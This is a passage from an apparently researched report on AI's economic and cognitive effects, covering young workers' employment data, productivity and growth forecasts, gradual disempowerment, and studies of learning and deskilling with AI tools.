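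By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It has widened by about four percentage points in the 11 months since, compared with 15 in the 32 months before. The widening has not sped up, although the longest time horizon METR had measured more than quadrupled between August 2025 and April 2026. If the gap kept widening at the pace of the last 11 months, it would reach about 36% by Amodei's final deadline in May 2030. That is well short of half, and a 36% gap would not mean that 36% of the jobs had gone. For his forecast to come true, the effect would have to speed up, which could happen if firms are slow to put new models to use.

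Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and three of their checks give reasons for caution. In one, they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, and the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

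Trends also differed before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, but the other 17 are harder to dismiss because the decline continued for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its earlier level.

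The third check compares the payroll data with a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. The 19% figure may therefore describe office work at larger firms fairly well but overstate the change across the country.

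### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only one of these factors can easily attribute the other's effects to it.

Remote work could reduce junior hiring even if AI can do none of the work. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. If they learn more slowly at home and take up more of a manager's time, an experienced applicant becomes the better choice.

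Lambert and Schindler tested the two explanations with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, much higher exposure to either one (by two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analyzed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

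AI is very unlikely to have started the decline in junior hiring, but it could have prolonged it. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when recent graduates' job prospects had already been worsening for years.

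Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different result when they adjusted for remote work. With Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap for the youngest workers fell only from 18 points to 15. Exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, also fell behind. When Brynjolfsson's team copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires in the payroll data. The remaining disagreement seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements and judged seniority partly by position, while Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls and judged it by age.

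Pay data give some support to the remote-work explanation. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than those in other occupations. He found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

Both explanations could be true. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and their data end in 2025. Remote work also does not obviously explain why the gap is widest where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

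### Graduates, and workers outside the United States

Unemployment figures look much less dramatic than the payroll gap. The rate for recent American graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer*. Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to others.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers both with and without degrees. Since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. This argument is good for the job market as a whole but weaker for exposed occupations, because a graduate who can't find an office job may take one that doesn't require a degree, which may leave someone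 else without work. About 42% of employed recent graduates held jobs that didn't require a degree in the quarter measured.

Researchers in Denmark can test this more directly because they can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and similar workers who did not use them. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users.

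Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young workers' employment had declined in AI-exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. If AI were replacing young workers, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces using it most.

AI use was common in both groups, which weakens that comparison. About 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. A firm may also hire fewer junior workers before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to improve. The records end in December 2024, before most of the growth in coding agents and other systems that carry out long tasks.

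Evidence from other countries is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a Swedish study that found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, and a German study whose negative estimate was not statistically significant after controlling for remote work and the recession. Across 110 economies, online job ads fell in exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank holds that existing evidence is not yet enough to attribute the pattern to either AI or remote work.

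### Why the results can all be right

Most of these findings are compatible because they answer different questions.

| Study | Group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | Number employed | 19% gap by June 2026 |
| Lambert and Schindler | New hires in four countries | Junior share of hires | Remote work predicts the fall better than AI, up to 2025 |
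| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | Unemployment | No significant relative rise |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | Earnings and hours | No average effect above 2% by the end of 2024 |

The payroll figures show that a large gap can coexist with a small loss of jobs. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, there were about 51 in exposed jobs and 47 in the rest, for a total of 98. Exposed jobs would have needed to grow to about 63 to keep pace, so 12 are "missing" by that standard. But the number of exposed jobs fell by only six, and total employment in the age group fell by two.

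A relative gap can appear even when no jobs are lost. If employment in exposed jobs had stayed level while employment elsewhere grew by 23%, the shortfall would also be 19%. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs.

Results also depend on how studies measure exposure to AI. Ratings of what AI could do in an occupation cover firms that have never used it, while surveys of adopters miss effects that reach everyone, such as a rival's lower prices. A real effect could therefore appear in one kind of study but not the other. In the dispute over remote work, by contrast, the two teams disagree about the cause of similar declines, and better data could show that one of them is wrong.

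### How far early evidence reaches

Payroll records are good at detecting changes that are still small and local. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up so little of the workforce that their losses barely affect total employment, so a forecaster who followed only the national figures would have missed them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, plan to update their main results every month and say they do not know whether the employment gap will grow faster, settle or reverse.

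AI's long-run effect on the economy depends on responses that take longer than the data cover. Customers may buy more as prices fall, new firms may hire people whom older firms turn away, and workers may change occupations. Some of this has begun in Denmark, where about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promote the tools have taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed workers, though these users were too few to affect the average. People who were already doing well may also have been more likely to change occupation.

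Beginners gain experience by doing the standardised work that managers are most willing to give to AI, so a firm that hires fewer of them can save money now and find in ten years that it has too few people able to check what AI produces. Employment figures for 2026 cannot show whether firms will find another way to train juniors, or whether AI will need less checking by then.

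## What do long-run forecasts say about the economy and society?

Employment data since ChatGPT's release cover less than four years, while some of AI's effects may take decades. For evidence over longer periods, economists turn to earlier general-purpose technologies, most often electricity. A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions.

### Why electric motors took forty years

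Edison's first central generating stations date from about 1881. Around 1900, electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) estimated that reaching 50% took roughly two more decades. By 1930 the share was 80%, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to every machine. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. According to David, they delayed further changes because it did not pay to scrap plants that still worked. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that this change saved energy, but that the greater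 benefit was more output from the same labour and capital.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of American manufacturing industries between the 1910s and the 1920s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright compared American and British electrification and rejected a purely technological explanation of that surge. The delay between a technology's introduction and its productivity gains therefore depends on a country's circumstances as well as on the technology. Forecasters can't assume the same forty-year delay for AI, especially since firms can change their software and approval rules without replacing their buildings.

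The spread of electric motors closely followed an S-curve. A logistic curve through 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1920 gives 81% for 1930. But a forecaster in 1900 who drew a straight line from zero in 1881 through 5% would have predicted that electric motors would not reach 50% until about 2070.

Amara's law, a saying attributed to Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Both errors can occur when those effects follow an S-curve, because enthusiasts expect the steep part too early and disappointed observers then assume the flat part will continue. But the saying is not an established regularity. It is hard to test because it gives no dates for either period, and people usually illustrate it with technologies that succeeded. Human spaceflight is a counterexample. Many people had expected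 it to advance much further, but the altitude record stood for 53 years after the Moon missions.

### The productivity J-curve

Even when firms do reorganise, official statistics may at first show productivity falling. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year, and ten of them spend two years redesigning how it works. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are building a better process, but the accounts do not record it as an investment. If output then rises to $11.5 million, measured productivity increases by 28% from its low point, which overstates the improvement in those years because some of the work behind it was done earlier. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

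Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). After adjusting for unrecorded investment related to computers and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

The J-curve may explain why most executives see no productivity gain from AI so far. But executives would give the same survey answers if AI simply didn't help, so weak productivity alone doesn't support the J-curve. Evidence that firms are spending heavily on new processes would.

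### Two estimates from one formula

Two economists have used almost the same formula to estimate how much AI will add to American productivity over ten years, and their estimates differ by a factor of 28. The formula comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) and rests on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the economy as a whole saves 0.5%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) changed two of the formula's four factors.

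| Factor | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 100% |
| Gain on each automated task | 27% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Product: gain over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's 27% is an average from early studies of call-centre agents and people doing writing tasks. His 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a system often costs more than the workers it would replace. Merali left out the 23%, arguing that running a language model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That change alone makes his result more than four times as large.

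He took the gain per task from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a task of about 26 minutes, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by a further 8%. Merali extended this for five years, the midpoint of the decade:

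1.813/0.92^5 - 1 = 1.751

This 175.1% is a gain in output per hour, but Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving. Someone who produces 2.751 times as much per hour does the same task in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% in the formula reduces the ten-year gain from 20% to about 7%. The 20% figure would be right only if firms could sell all the extra output at today's prices. Merali's method also puts no limit on the gain, even though the economy would save only 11.3% (19.9% × 57%) if AI did every exposed task for free.

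After this correction, the biggest disagreement is over what share of exposed tasks is worth automating. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% would cut the gain from 7% to 1.7%. Neither value is convincing. Acemoglu's 23% is based on the costs of vision systems, which are weak evidence about language models, but Merali's 100% leaves out the costs of checking the work and reorganising the firm, which can exceed the cost of running the model. If half the exposed tasks were worth automating, the gain would be 3.6% over the decade.

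Merali's experiment also gives reasons for caution about the gain per task. AI raised base earnings by 83 cents a minute on analysis and writing, but by only 18 cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that required several steps with outside tools. Participants used ordinary chatbots with limited tools, so current agents may do better. On the analytical tasks, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, but people using those models averaged about 4.3. Firms may therefore get the full benefit only after they change who does the work, much as factories had to abandon shafts and belts to get the full benefit of electric power.

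Other estimates lie between the two. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, or about 4% to 14% over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) builds on Acemoglu's framework and puts the gain at 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in the first decade and only 0.05 a year over the next four decades. The effect fades because the model has a limited set of tasks to automate, and growth returns to its old rate once firms have automated them.

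Critics object most to that limit. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its most important channels. New products and faster scientific research, for instance, add to growth without making an existing task cheaper. The 19.9% figure also dates from 2023 and describes what language models could do then. A ten-year forecast that keeps it fixed assumes that better models will not take on new kinds of task, which is hard to believe after the past three years. Merali also keeps the figure fixed, and says his estimate could be a lower bound because it ignores AI's effect on research.

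### When growth becomes explosive

Models of explosive growth treat AI as a kind of worker that companies can build, rather than only a tool for existing work. Today, buying more machines without hiring more people brings diminishing returns, because somebody has to operate them. If AI could do all the work, firms could increase the number of workers along with the number of machines. Suppose a system costs $100,000, does work worth $30,000 a year after running costs, and its owner spends all of that on more systems. The number of systems then grows by 30% a year. This is far faster than any economy has grown for long, but the growth rate stays constant.

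Growth becomes explosive when the new systems also do research that makes every system more productive. The rate of growth then rises with the size of the economy. A simple version is

dY/dt = g · Y^(1 + e)

Here Y is output compared with today's, g is today's growth rate, and e is how strongly the growth rate responds as output rises. If e is zero, the economy doubles at regular intervals. If e is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 20 years, the next two take 10 and 5, and output would become infinite after 40 years. With the same first doubling and an e of 0.5, that would take 68 years. If ideas become harder to find faster than research grows, e is negative and growth slows down. No economy can become infinite, so a positive e means that growth accelerates until something outside the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, stops it.

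Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed economic models and found that automating both production and research could end the steady growth of the past two centuries, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour, but acknowledge that regulation or physical limits might prevent such growth.

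The main objection is that the tasks AI can't do would hold back growth across the economy, like the bottleneck in AI research. Economists associate this with William Baumol, who observed that services whose productivity hardly improves, such as live music, take a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten or a hundred times cheaper, while the other half still needs the same amount of human work. How much richer people become depends on whether they can use more of the cheaper half in place of the other.

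| Can cheap goods replace the rest? | Real income if half becomes 10 times cheaper | If it becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| Partly, so half of spending still goes to each | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Easily (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |

In the first row, making goods free could at most double real income. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to do nearly every essential task, or people to switch easily to what AI can do. Firms must also be able to keep building whatever AI runs on, and research must keep finding new ideas fast enough.

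Much of this dispute comes from the starting assumptions. Growth cannot explode in a model that reserves a fixed set of essential tasks for people, but human labour is no longer a bottleneck if the model assumes AI can replace all of it. It would help to know how the set of tasks only humans can do changes as AI improves, and whether the last tasks prove much harder to automate than the earlier ones. Customers may also want a person to do some jobs even if a machine could do them better.

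In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared five published scenarios for world output per person up to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. They think the economic estimates differ mainly because AI researchers assume AGI and most economists do not. They take a "post-growth" position, which opposes the pursuit of economic growth in rich countries, and warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They expect the extra production to outweigh any efficiency gains from AI. Even people who reject their politics need to explain where the energy and materials for explosive growth would come from.

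### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They expect AI to be transformative, like electricity and the internet, but think the change will take decades. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects depend on choices by firms and governments.

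Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and people adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. Better benchmark results would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only in use. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect human jobs to shift towards specifying and supervising what it does.

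People who expect fast change reply that sufficiently capable AI would remove some of these limits. Firms would have to reorganize much less to use an AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does. In the AI 2027 scenario, highly capable AI helps build factories and robots in special zones where governments have lifted ordinary regulations, so change no longer depends on existing firms. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

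The evidence so far supports each side in a different part of the economy. Most firms have changed slowly despite rapid progress in the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI companies have adopted the models quickly, which appears to have sped up their research. Their developers are the first users of the models they build, can check much of the output automatically and need few outside permissions. Hospitals and courts have none of these advantages, so the case for slow change is strong for them but weaker for the pace of AI research.

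Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote *AI 2027* set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agree that AI could soon saturate most benchmarks and still fail at everyday tasks, and that governments need the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They still disagree, mainly about whether strong AGI will come soon and how much power it could gain before institutions adapt.

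### The same forecasters on 2030 and 2050

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts from companies and policy organisations, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. The same respondents made forecasts for a near date and a distant one, first overall and then assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts of average annual growth in American output over the five years before each date.

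| Group | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. Even if it happened, they expected growth in 2050 to be comparable to that of the decades after the Second World War, when it averaged about 4%. An economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% growth, rather than 28 years at 2.5%, but no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth.

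The economists' overall growth forecasts look the same for 2030 and 2050, although the reason they gave most often for expecting modest growth was slow diffusion, often citing electrification as an example. If slow diffusion is the reason, growth should be higher in 2050, when the delay would be largely over. Part of the explanation is that other forecasters expect growth to fall as the population ages. Most official and private forecasts are around 2% for the late 2020s, and the two that reach the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. The gap between the economists' forecasts and these therefore grows from about half a point in 2030 to about a point in 2050. But the economists' productivity growth forecasts, 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for 2050, are both about 0.4 points above the Congressional Budget Office's. On that measure, they do not expect AI's contribution to growth to increase after 2030.

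Forecasts for work change more between 2030 and 2050. In early 2025, 62.6% of American adults were in the labor force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. The median economist expected 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. The 2050 forecast falls to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid, compared with 59.2% if it is slow. The difference is equivalent to about 10 million people. The economists were also much less certain about the rapid case, in which their combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%.

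The survey results also challenge O'Neill and colleagues' explanation of why forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve. Both findings can hold, since published models are often based on very different AI systems, while survey respondents all received the same descriptions. If the survey finding is right, better forecasts of capability would settle only a small part of the argument among experts.

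Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so they may be unrepresentative. They also answered before Claude Mythos Preview and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and might now put the probability of rapid progress above 14%. Their forecasts of the effects of rapid progress depend less on that news.

A survey of AI researchers produced a much longer delay, with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, down from 2164 in the previous survey. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the time needed for economic deployment. That explanation is doubtful, because respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about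 occupations. The gap is therefore poor evidence that people will keep their jobs for 69 years after AI can do them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy could grow quickly while most people lose their say in how society works. They start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence also gives people leverage when they strike or refuse to cooperate.

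If AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, institutions that keep relying on people fall behind their competitors. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but over time wages make up a smaller part of income, governments get more of their revenue from AI companies, and AI systems produce more of the culture that shapes what people want. These losses reinforce one another, because people with less money have less influence over the laws that might protect them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and by the time most people notice, they may be unable to reverse it.

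Oil states offer a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its citizens, and many such governments are unresponsive to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, if they are already strong beforehand.

Critics also point out that rights do not depend entirely on usefulness. Pensioners have considerable political influence, although most no longer work. The comparison is imperfect, because the state still depends on other people who work, and many of them expect to become pensioners themselves. Another objection is that people could use loyal AI assistants to follow politics, manage their property and resist unfavourable changes. That would help only if most people had assistants as good as those of large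 firms and governments, and if acting together were still more effective than each person looking after their own interests.

The economists forecast that more than half of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. If so, firms and governments will still need many of them, which suggests that the argument's central condition is still distant. In the same forecasts, the richest tenth of households hold 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. Influence could therefore become much more concentrated long before work disappears.

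## What does using AI do to people's thinking, over months and over decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to shift towards supervising AI. Supervisors would need to know the work well enough to catch the AI's mistakes, and people mostly learn that by doing the work themselves. If AI does it instead, supervisors could lose the skills they need, or never gain them.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering or drafting, to a tool. If a student uses a chatbot for her algebra homework, her homework marks measure how well she performs with the tool, and a closed-book exam measures how well she performs without it. Her ability to learn could be measured by how much calculus she can then learn from a textbook without the chatbot. Researchers have mostly measured performance with and without AI. They have hardly tested the ability to learn, although the biggest long-run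 worries are about losing it.

### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. According to an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes at a school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or devices.

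The team randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Kind of practice | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score |
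|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss is 5.4 percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' scores vary). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores unchanged.

GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam question to a similar practice problem. Where GPT Base often used a wrong method, students who relied on it did much worse on the practice problem, but there was little sign of extra harm on the matching exam question. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?", and the team concluded that the main problem was copying.

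The students with GPT Base also did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

Because the exam came straight after the practice, the experiment shows that students learned less from a practice period when a chatbot did the problems, but it does not show that their mathematical ability declined.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect among American adults in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, about half the participants had GPT-5 available in a sidebar while they worked on 12 fraction problems. Everyone then worked on three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these last three and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

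Much of that gap probably came from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledged. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could solve that many by asking GPT-5. The final sample left out 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In a second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, the team screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

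The smaller gap, 0.2 standard deviations, is the better estimate and is close to the loss in the Turkish experiment. But participants' pay didn't depend on right answers, and few adults need to get better at fractions, so letting the chatbot do the work was a reasonable choice. People who want to learn something may use a chatbot differently.

A third example comes from programming. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which access to AI reduced people's mastery of a code library that was new to them.

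### Trials in which AI improved learning

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class, with technical help from the researchers, who randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools at once and which would wait a term. Some instructors built coaches that answered questions with questions. Others built tutors for exam practice, or simulated managers and customers for students to interview.

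The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when the team analysed whole classes and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. A gain of 0.32 would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The 95% interval for the 0.32 estimate is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, because the team had only 44 usable results, each from one class in one term. Attendance, homework activity and course ratings did not measurably change.

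Two members of the Turkish team, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on this trial. Li and colleagues think the results differ because instructors know their own students, while earlier studies gave everyone the same tool. That is plausible, but the trial was too small to compare designs. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, so their tools resembled GPT Tutor more than GPT Base. The tools also provided extra practice questions, which might have helped without any AI.

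An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

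The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. This may explain why an unrestricted chatbot helped here but did harm in the Turkish school. Students learning about a topic can hand over some of the writing and spend more time on the topic, whereas students practising mathematics learn by solving the problems themselves.

Other short-term experiments have had similar results. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which university physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active-learning classes. That comparison measured only immediate gains.

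### Brain recordings and self-reports

One of the most publicized studies is also among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between parts of the brain, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

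In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without help, and their brain connectivity was still reduced in some frequency bands. The study lasted four months, and the team called the harm they believed they had found "cognitive debt."

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the MIT study's design needed about 159 participants. With 18 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more, almost five times the effect in the mathematics experiments. The MIT team also ran up to a thousand statistical tests without clearly explaining how they had corrected for chance findings. Participants in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already written about, so familiarity could explain some of the change.

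The quoting result is easier to believe, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because people naturally find it hard to quote sentences they did not write. Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which, as Stanković and colleagues point out, doesn't fit the idea that any outside help creates cognitive debt.

Surveys of workers have a different weakness, which is that they rely on people's accounts of their own thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions of using generative AI. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, report that workers with more confidence in the AI described less critical thinking. Those with more confidence in their own ability, or in their ability to judge the AI's output, described more. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) adds that the kind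 of thinking changed, from producing material to checking and combining it.

All of this comes from what workers said about themselves. The Turkish students could not tell that they had learned less, so there is no strong reason to think office workers can tell whether they are thinking less. A worker who reports less effort may have lost no skill and simply had an easier task. A survey of 666 people by Gerlich, cited in *PAUSE* (2026), has the same problem. It found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but people who think less critically may turn to AI more often.

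### Skilled professionals

Colonoscopy provides the best evidence on experienced workers. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports figures from Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

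If the software caused this decline, the doctors had become noticeably worse at working without it within three months. But nobody assigned the patients at random, so the mix of patients may have changed, especially if the doctors began to use AI for some kinds of case and not others. The two periods were also at different times of year.

A longer study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

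| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps while they had the software. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than at the start.

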